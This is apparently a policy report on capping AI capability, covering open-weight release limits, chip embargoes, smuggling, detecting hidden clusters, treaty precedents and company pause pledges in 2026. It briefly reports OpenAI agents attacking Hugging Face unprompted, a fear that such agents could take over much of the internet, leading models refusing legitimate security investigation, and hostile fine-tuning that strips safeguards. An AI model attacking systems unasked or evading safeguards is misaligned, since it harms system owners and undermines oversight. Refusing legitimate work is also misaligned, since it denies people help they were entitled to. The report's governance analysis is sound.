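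These measures might reduce Chinese companies' business in the United States, but they would do little to support a cap. Banning Kimi K3 in one country would not affect copies elsewhere, and a rule based on nationality would allow an American company to publish an equally capable model.

A limit on release would also hurt Chinese companies more than the leading American ones, because the Chinese companies have won foreign users with cheap open models that are nearly as good as the American ones. China could therefore see a limit as protection for American sales and ask for something in return. But its companies may not oppose every restraint. In August Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation,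 told Reuters he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

### Is openness worth the risk under a cap?

The case for openness includes examples from computer security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, its staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails made leading American models refuse to help. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software, which the maintainers can now repair. Openness also helps safety researchers, because some methods for studying how a model works need direct access to its weights.

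Open models are also valuable to countries without a leading developer. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which have the graphics chips that AI needs. Other countries can download a small model and adapt it to their own languages and institutions without sending their data abroad. A cap could strengthen the case for open models, because the few companies that own the best permitted models would face no competition from better ones. Publishing some of those models would be one way to share the benefits.

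Gomes objects to restrictions mainly because they push people towards unsupervised sources. He points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations had evidence or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show people evading restrictions on products that already exist. They are weaker evidence about a limit on future releases, because people can't turn to an unsupervised copy of a model that nobody has published. The objection therefore depends on how many developers the cap covers. If it left out one capable publisher, users everywhere could switch to that company's models, and the members would have given up the benefits of openness without preventing the release.

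Gomes would rather put controls into AI chips than restrict distribution. But one of his proposed rules would tie models at about the current frontier to verified hardware to prevent unauthorised copying. That would preserve open access to smaller models but come close to banning open weights at the frontier.

Despite all these benefits, there is a case for a short delay before an open release, because a developer can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw an open one. Even poor tests can justify the delay when the possible harm is large and permanent. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 1 a month, with a 2% chance of letting somebody cross the ceiling and cause a harm of 500. The expected harm is 10. Waiting two weeks for tests gives up a benefit of 0.5, so it is worthwhile if the tests would catch at least 5% of the dangerous cases and the developer would then cancel the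 release.

The decision to publish is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because when several developers have similar models, any one of them can make the capability public even if the others choose not to.

### Release limits, delays and tests

Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.ai, propose judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could modify it to do. Developers would publish models whose risk remained acceptable even after malicious changes, limit or stage access to riskier ones, and suspend the release of any model that crossed a red line. This amounts to a lower ceiling for release. A company with a commercial interest in open weights helped write the framework, but it is voluntary and leaves the judgement to the developer.

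The framework also leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it more dangerous. Caps are mostly meant to prevent loss of control, so a treaty could not simply adopt the framework's limits. If a model just below the cap is safe but a modified version is not, publishing its weights raises the risk of losing control, because many more people could then modify it.

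A release rule could compare each new model with those already available. Publishing another model of the same ability adds little risk, and a rule that allowed it would preserve much of the competition among open developers. But the rule would have to keep the permitted level fixed. If it allowed each release to be, say, one point better than the last, ten releases would raise the published level by ten points, although each looked harmless on its own.

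Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have the model. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings during the two weeks before the planned release of its weights. It also acknowledged that it would have no control over modifications after the release. If a cap's release limit is too high, a two-week delay only postpones by two weeks when somebody can start pushing the model towards the ceiling.

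Some forms of release between fully open and fully closed let a developer recall a model later. The developer can give access only to approved researchers, or keep part of the model on its own servers so that nobody can run it independently. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part, and that nobody knows how much of a frontier model would have to be hidden to prevent this. Encryption that lets people use a model without seeing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.3.

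Testing before release is most useful if the testers try to modify the model. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had published such tests from before release. Even a thorough test shows only what the testers achieved with the methods and money they had. A regulator would have to add a margin for later improvements, and the earlier example suggests that, for a long cap, this margin could be larger than the gain measured in the test.

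### Can training make a model resist modification?

If developers could make a model resist modification, the release limit could be closer to the ceiling. So far, training a finished model to resist has worked poorly. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

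Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data looked more promising, because fine-tuning can't revive knowledge that a model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on filtered data and reported that the models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. But OpenAI's researchers found a form of filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss, which suggests that the result depends on how the filtering is done.

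*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on the positive result too. How fast a model learns something depends partly on its parameterisation, the way its internal numbers represent what it computes. The experimenters changed the parameterisation of an unfiltered model and easily reproduced the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues had found in a filtered one. They infer that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. The filtered model would still lack the dangerous knowledge when released, but an attacker might restore that knowledge more easily than the earlier results implied.

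Even reliable versions of these methods would solve only part of the problem for a cap. Filtering can remove a subject, such as part of biology, while leaving the rest of the model useful. But a cap on general ability covers planning, programming and research skill, which no developer can filter out without making the model worse at the work people want it for. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking, for example, came alongside its gains in ordinary programming. For general ability, the only safeguard that remains after a model's weights are published is how far the model falls below the cap.

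## Can projects outside the agreement be found and starved of chips?

A capability cap could work without every state signing if the signatories kept other states from getting enough AI chips to reach it. Very few companies make these chips, so a handful of governments could probably stop new supplies. Finding existing chips is harder, and it gets harder as better training methods let smaller clusters do the same work. A state with its own chips and nuclear weapons could also openly exceed the cap and dare the signatories to stop it.

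In the ten-actor example, an actor that holds back loses 7 and brings 2 to each of the ten. Suppose nine join and the tenth has a 70% chance of ruining the cap. Each member can then expect 18 × 0.3 − 7 = −1.6, so the nine would do better to give up. If cutting off the tenth actor's chips reduced that chance to 20%, each member could expect 18 × 0.8 − 7 = 7.4. The nine could then keep the cap without the tenth, and each would still be better off as long as enforcing the embargo took less than 7.4 from it.

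An embargo also removes much of the reward for free riding. An actor stays out to avoid losing the 7, but without chips it loses much of that anyway, and it can't use the supervised computing available to members. Most importantly, an embargo doesn't depend on persuasion, so it can restrain a government that rejects the cap's aim.

### Who could close the supply chain?

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory placed beside it. TSMC makes almost all the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to the memory. It prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML makes.

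| Stage | Main companies | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American firms | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Processors and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | United States |

An outsider needs every stage of chip production, so members can block it by controlling any one of them. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands together control chip design, the machines that print chips, and nearly all processor production. China is trying to reproduce each stage at home, so if it stayed out of the agreement, it could supply itself and perhaps, in time, other holdouts.

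A coalition of these four members would still leave out the two South Korean memory makers. One of them, Samsung, also makes advanced processors, using ASML machines it already owns, so South Korea would be the most valuable fifth member. The MIRI Technical Governance Team avoids the problem by assuming a coalition of China, the United States and "their close allies".

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of enforcement to work for some years. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret, and if members couldn't track a known factory's output, they could halt its production. Secret factories become more feasible if simpler chips are enough to train a dangerous system. Even then, they would be easier to find than the data centres using their chips.

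The MIRI team also expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out and become obsolete. If a fifth of an outsider's chips fail each year, about half are left after three years. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, each remaining chip achieves 27 times as much, and the outsider can do about fourteen times as much as when the embargo began. Two-thirds of its chips would have to fail every year to cancel out that progress. An embargo therefore slows an outsider but cannot stop its progress unless members also keep better training methods from reaching it.

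### How well have export controls worked?

The closest real test is the American attempt, begun in 2022, to keep advanced AI chips from China. US officials believe smugglers have brought at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to a Bloomberg report from autumn 2026 relayed in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Scher and colleagues gave a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s in 2025.

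The 115,000 chips are less than 0.6% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. But if each performed as well as an H100 and one project had them all, it could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in under four months. The highest limit in any of the proposals is 10^27 FLOP. Controls that stop nearly all sales can therefore still let through enough chips to break a cap.

Criminal cases give only a partial view of chip smuggling. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* counts roughly six American prosecutions and adds that Taiwan charged several people in August over 74 servers worth about $40 million. For the largest American case, against people connected with the server maker Super Micro, GZERO Media reports charges of illegally sending $510 million worth of servers to China, while Engadget reports $2.5 billion in sales to a company in Bangkok. The larger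 figure may include servers that prosecutors have not traced to China.

Chinese companies have had access to far more chips legally. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to them between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved chips haven't necessarily been shipped, but the number is more than seven times the officials' minimum estimate for smuggling. The approved chips include Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, though it isn't Nvidia's best product.

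Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. They lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). President Biden's government announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it, so data centres in countries such as Singapore could keep buying advanced chips without a licence. In November 2026 the administration introduced licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and required some overseas data centres to identify their end users.

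The controls have coincided with rapid growth in China's chip industry. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese makers held 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, and that Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. The article comes from a minor news site, and market shares are a poor measure of output because Chinese firms gain share whenever Nvidia has to sell less.

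Keeping chips from outsiders would be easier under an AI cap that included China, because the largest restricted buyer would be a member and its factories would be under supervision. The remaining outsiders would have less money and no comparable chip industry. But the American record shows how hard it is for a government to keep refusing profitable sales. Most of the chips in these figures were sold with the approval of the government that wrote the rules, not smuggled. A coalition would need several governments to keep refusing such sales for as long as the cap lasted.

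### What the MIRI draft does about non-members

Scher and colleagues' draft would allow only members to own large clusters of AI chips or the factories that make them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, including smartphone processors. Even members would need the governing council's unanimous approval to buy chip-making machines, so that a state couldn't join, build a chip industry and then leave.

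To keep chips from reaching outsiders, members would register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and treat broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Outsiders could still rent computing from supervised sites, where inspectors would check for forbidden training. The draft's commentary suggests banning these rentals if supervision proves insufficient.

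Members would also have a duty not to assist prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying equipment. The wording is meant to cover work split between countries. For example, if a company in one country employed someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each country would have to stop its part.

If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members would usually begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft then permits "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The state taking action would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or try to change the outsider's government, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

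A state that wanted to leave would have to give up its chip-making machines as well as its large clusters, and it would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. A state with 100,000 H100s could complete a prohibited 10^27 FLOP run in four months, so the twelve-month notice period is useful only if inspectors keep control of the chips throughout.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They cite an estimate that secure controls of this kind would take two to five years to develop.

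### How outsiders could undermine the agreement

The MIRI Technical Governance Team says the most obvious threat is an outsider that deliberately builds superintelligence, but it lists several others:

- Members have to watch even harmless outsiders, and the expense discourages states from joining and sharing it.
- Members could secretly move research to an outsider's territory, and the suspicion that they were doing so could destroy trust.
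- A few leading researchers could move to a non-member and greatly increase its ability.
- A state might rush to finish before anyone could stop it. Members that doubted they could stop it might then abandon the cap and join the race.
- An outsider might produce a model more capable than any the members have, which would make even running existing models more dangerous.
- Outsiders' research on chips and algorithms could reduce the size of cluster needed for dangerous work.
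- Companies outside the agreement could undercut members' companies.

Chip controls do little to stop the movement of people and ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred may be critical. A group that small is easier to monitor, but a few departures would do more damage. The MIRI team proposes threatening arrest for people who do prohibited research abroad, and paying former AI developers to do safer work. The second idea has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

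The team thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage. This estimate may be too optimistic if the state can learn from work that others published before the cap, or if it already has a large stock of chips.

### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments have to stop supervised facilities from breaking the rules, bring every new chip under supervision, and find existing chips that nobody supervises. For each task, they ask whether the available methods still work as the compute needed for a violation falls and smaller facilities become a threat.

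The first two tasks remain workable as facilities shrink. The first costs more, but inspectors monitor chips individually and can cut a site's power as a last resort. The second remains workable because so few factories make the chips. The third is the first to fail as facilities shrink, because a small data centre looks much like an ordinary commercial building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. There are also many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), against 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW.

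The table combines their findings with MIRI's estimates of training times.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | Time to train with 10^27 FLOP | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 320 years | Very hard |

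A cap of 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to enforce at first, because only a facility large enough for inspectors to notice could exceed it within a few years. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 100 chips could break the rule in four months, and inspectors could not count on finding it. Today such a violation would probably produce nothing dangerous. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that now takes 100,000 chips four months to train would take only 10,000 chips the same time after about two years, and 1,000 chips after about four. Members would then need to find facilities that current methods often miss.

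Records of chip sales can help. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It knows less about where the chips are, since the large sites it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, but the bound isn't reassuring, because a million H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in twelve days.

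All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could build secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

The 10,000 figure also rests on a single analysis. A program that identifies data centres in satellite images recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The result is good evidence that large sites can be found, but weak evidence that small ones cannot. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, and Scher and colleagues also think these agencies could probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their evidence on deliberate hiding is thin, and they do not cover legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other, or what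 governments would do after finding a violation.

If members track all new chips, they need to search their own territory for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. They have to keep searching for chips held by outsiders, who have no duty to declare anything or admit inspectors. An outsider may not hide its data centre, in which case members would easily find it by satellite but would still have to decide what to do about it.

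Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in home computers. At the threefold rate, an ability that needs 10^27 FLOP today would, in about seven years, need only as much computation as 16 H100s can do in a year. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of that size unsupervised. Volunteers pooling their machines over the internet could add to the problem. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and say it would be wrong to try, so they would restrict research instead. A cap that depends on controlling hardware can therefore last only a limited time unless those research restrictions work.

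### Could members use force against a nuclear-armed state?

Scher and colleagues draw their precedents for protective actions mostly from efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the Security Council responded with sanctions.

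These cases suggest that governments are much more willing to attack a state before it has nuclear weapons than afterwards. Several possible holdouts, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, already have them. A strike on a data centre in one of these countries could start a nuclear war, which is the sort of catastrophe the cap is supposed to prevent.

The MIRI team considers superintelligence even more dangerous than nuclear war, so it can justify accepting some risk of nuclear war to stop a project that might build it. Governments in the agreement might disagree. Suppose a strike would certainly stop the project, and a nuclear war would be a third as harmful as the disaster the project might cause. A government that put the chance of disaster at 10% would accept up to a 30% risk of war, while one that put it at 1% would accept only 3%. A holdout that expected the more sceptical governments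 to get their way would have little reason to fear an attack.

Under the draft, however, the sceptics might not get to decide, because any member could act on "credible evidence" and the council would review the action afterwards. This recreates the unilateralist's curse, because the most alarmed government decides whether to attack. If each of twenty members had an independent 2% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there would be a 33% chance that at least one did. The review is also a weak safeguard against the strongest members, since the council acts by consensus and the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

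The promise not to retaliate binds only members. The draft bases the right to act on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States dispute whether this permits an attack on a danger that has not yet appeared, and a holdout would almost certainly argue that it does not.

Less violent measures, such as sabotage, may still gain time. Fifteen years passed between the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the 2025 airstrikes, although diplomacy and sanctions also helped delay the programme. Sabotage that delayed an AI project would be valuable if members used the time to make AI safer. But a nuclear-armed state could retaliate against sabotage too, so the coalition's best chance is to keep such a state from acquiring a large stock of chips.

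### Who pays for enforcement, and who controls it?

Watching outsiders is expensive. In the earlier case of two leaders and eight followers, each leader gains 5 from a cap between the two. If watching each follower costs 1 and the leaders split the total of 8 equally, each leader's gain falls to 1. If six followers then join and share the cost equally, only two outsiders are left to watch, so the total falls to 2, or 0.25 for each of the eight members.

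But the later followers have little reason to contribute intelligence about outsiders. It is close to a best-shot good, since one agency's discovery can warn every member. The MIRI draft encourages members to help search non-member countries but doesn't require it, and under the draft the council's members, initially just the United States and China, fund the regular budget. Both would probably spy on potential rivals anyway, so the search may not lack money. But other members would then depend on two governments' intelligence, and might doubt an accusation that suited one of them.

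States without a leading AI company may also see the arrangement as a cartel. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP in any member state need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The American and Chinese governments receive all the information the technical body collects, and can amend the agreement without a vote by other members. The two countries would also host most of the strongest models trained before the cap, and their companies could keep selling them.

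An earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website shares power more widely. Each member has a vote in a conference that sets the budget and elects ten of the council's fifteen seats. An international agency approves training runs. This would be easier to defend as fair, but it would give rivals of the two leaders more influence over inspections and access to sensitive information.

Supporters can reply that states have accepted unequal treaties before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, yet it has 191 parties, partly because it promises the others access to peaceful nuclear technology. The AI draft similarly offers supervised chips. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea left it, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. A single outsider could ruin an AI cap, so near-universal membership is less reassuring in that case.

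Resentment could also weaken the embargo. A large country that cannot buy chips and has no say in the rules has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, as China did under American controls. Members can make that less attractive by offering dependable access to permitted AI and a real share in decisions, but each concession reduces the control that made a small coalition workable.

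## Can a cap among a few leaders hold while others catch up?

A cap among a few leaders could hold after outsiders reach it, because nobody would yet have built anything it forbids, but it probably could not hold after an outsider exceeded it. Small groups of states have kept limits on weapons for more than a decade, but mostly when outsiders needed many years to catch up. The closest followers in AI need months. In 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development, but neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to a limit, and competition law made it risky for the companies to agree on one themselves.

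### Drawing level and overtaking

When an outsider reaches the cap, the members lose their advantage, because customers and armed forces can get equally capable AI elsewhere. The cap still serves its purpose, since nobody has built the systems it forbids. But if an outsider builds a system above the cap, the members' restraint leaves them behind without giving them the safety they wanted.

Members may abandon the cap when an outsider draws level because they fear it will overtake them. In the earlier case, two leaders each lose 7 by holding back and each provide a benefit of 6 to everyone, so each gains 12 − 7 = 5. If an outsider has a chance p of overtaking them and ruining the benefit, each leader can expect 12(1 − p) − 7, which is a gain if p is below about 42%. If the outsider draws level and each leader loses another 3 in sales and military advantage, the expected gain falls to 12(1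 − p) − 10. The leaders then do better to abandon the cap once p exceeds about 17%.

The members would find p hard to judge because a free rider and a government that rejects the cap's aim behave the same way until they reach the ceiling, where the free rider would stop and the other would carry on. Neither has any duty to show the members its plans.

An outsider would probably progress more slowly above the cap than below it, because it would have nobody to copy. But the leaders would also need time to respond, since a 10^27 FLOP training run takes about four months on 100,000 H100 chips. If an outsider could overtake the leaders three months after catching up, leaders that wanted to match it would have to start training a month before it caught up, while its intentions were still unclear.

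### The leaders' four choices

As followers approach, the leaders can admit them, stop them, raise the ceiling or abandon the cap.

A follower is easiest to bring into a cap while it is far behind, because the cap does not restrict it until its models get close. A follower about to reach the cap would have to give up its next model to join. By then the members also need its signature more urgently, so it can demand more in return.

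To stop a follower, the members have to find its project and then deny it chips, sabotage the work or, if the state behind it cannot retaliate severely, use force. A chip embargo has to begin well before the follower gets close to the cap.

Raising the ceiling keeps the leaders ahead, but it requires either evidence that more capable systems are safe or a willingness to accept more danger. If the leaders raise it just enough to preserve their lead, the followers' progress determines how fast it rises. Suppose the followers progress at half the leaders' old speed. The leaders can then slow to half speed as well, so two years of progress takes four. In effect, the cap then only slows progress. Finke also expects a compute limit to rise in steps, but only after the members agree that they have met safety conditions. A rival catching up is not evidence that those conditions have been met.

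Abandoning the cap is a useful option only if the leaders have kept the chips and staff they need to restart. If they did restart, the race would resume with more developers at about the same level, and in most of the race models described earlier, developers take more risks when their rivals are closer. The leaders could still be better off than if they had never stopped, provided they had used the time to make their systems safer.

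### What naval and nuclear limits show about outsiders

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Finke considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, although several members broke them in spirit or outright. The treaty also shifted some of the competition to cruisers, which it limited in size but not in number.

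Japan, a member, ended the treaty, and outsiders had little to do with it. The peace settlement after the First World War restricted Germany to small warships, and the Soviet Union could not yet build modern battleships. Japan's government resented being held to 60% of the American tonnage and gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. It began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in 1937 and completed it in December 1941. Japan's rivals therefore had seven years to respond between the notice and the ship's completion.

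The other powers tried to adapt. In 1935 Britain separately agreed to let Germany have a fleet 35% as large as Britain's, but Germany cancelled the agreement in 1939. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France agreed to keep the 35,000-ton ceiling among themselves. Two years later they raised it to 45,000 tons because Japan would not reveal what it was building. The Yamato was still far larger than the new ceiling allowed. Members can raise a ceiling to match an outsider only if they know what the outsider is building.

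Outsiders played a larger part in ending the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. When the United States withdrew in 2002, President Bush said that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". He also cited the collapse of the Soviet Union, so outsiders were not the only reason. No rogue state had an arsenal remotely comparable to either member's, which suggests that a leader may leave an agreement long before any outsider catches up.

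The Nuclear Suppliers Group dealt with followers by admitting them. Seven states founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. They agreed on conditions for selling nuclear material and equipment. France took part although it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 members. Members gave up only certain sales, a much smaller sacrifice than stopping AI development at a ceiling. The group also had no power over outside suppliers, such as the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

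The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known example of holding back followers. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine states have them today. Kennedy's figure was a warning rather than a careful forecast, and the treaty was not the only reason the number stayed low. American protection made nuclear weapons less necessary for allies such as West Germany and Japan, and weapons programmes were expensive.

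The treaty also required little restraint from the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads after it took effect in 1970, so they kept a huge advantage over any newcomer. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea each built their first nuclear device after 1970, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Four newcomers in more than fifty years is a good result for a treaty meant to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But if a single AI system above the cap could cause a catastrophe, a cap with the same record would have failed after four years, when the first newcomer exceeded it.

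### How quickly should a member be able to leave?

Finke bases a withdrawal rule on how quickly outsiders could catch up. In the scenario behind the rule, a state outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre. Construction could take as little as four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let members resume work by the time the outsider was ready to train. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, of which only about 28% had notice periods that short.

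The table compares this with the six months in Miotti's draft and the twelve months in Scher and colleagues' draft. It assumes that a member gives notice on the day construction begins and that both sides then need four months for training.

| Notice period | When the member finishes training | Position if the outsider builds in 4 months | Position if the outsider builds in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
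| 4 months | Month 8 | Level | 8 months ahead |
| 6 months | Month 10 | 2 months behind | 6 months ahead |
| 12 months | Month 16 | 8 months behind | Level |

If the members took two months to notice the construction, every result would be two months worse for them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member that left could not respond by training, because it would already have surrendered its large clusters.

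A short notice period also lets a member that simply wants to race leave just as quickly. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, citing the relative success of the naval treaty and disputes over withdrawals from nuclear treaties. Even without a clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave after certain fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as such a change.

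Finke's proposed agreement would last five years and could be extended by two. If the leading Chinese companies did not join, they would probably reach the ceiling long before the first term ended. The proposal avoids this problem by assuming that China has signed.

### Company promises that depend on rivals

Leading companies already make some safety commitments conditional on what others do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

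OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Each rule protects a careful company from falling behind a careless one. But a pause that requires a significant lead will rarely happen when the leading companies are close together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's proposals, reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At most one of them can have a significant lead over all the others, and often none will.

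In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute said it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its conditions, which include the participation of several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep this promise, because at least one rival would always refuse. The promise would still be useful in a formal agreement that let inspectors check whether the conditions had been met. Without inspection, each company can wait indefinitely for the others to act.

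### The attempt to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies called on the US government to help pace the AI race, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). The companies' leaders were also making proposals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and pressure outsiders by controlling their access to frontier models and markets.

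By August the leading companies seemed to be slowing down at the same time without a formal agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Drivers obey the flag because officials can penalise them, but no official had that power over AI companies.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the improvement of AI without halting it. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

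- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

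Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it. Zuckerberg argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument applies better to harm to customers than to harm to other people. Nvidia sells the chips used to develop AI, so slower development could reduce its orders.

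China's foreign ministry responded by accusing American executives of spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation, according to The Insider, citing The Washington Post. The newspaper Global Times called the plan part of a Cold War playbook. President Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared.

An opinion piece in The Brussels Times argues that China might refuse a ceiling even if it shared the concern about safety, because the ceiling would stop China just as its advantages were growing. Chinese models were closing the gap, and China was adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, the American share of usage had fallen from about 70% to about 30% in a year. China had also helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization in July, which could give states outside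 an American-led cap another group to join.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later in September. Their governments agreed to set up a communication line for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, but they did not agree on a cap. The line could help prevent a misunderstanding about an accident, and the talks could later cover a cap. On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted a slowdown, were able to sign because the accord sets no cap.

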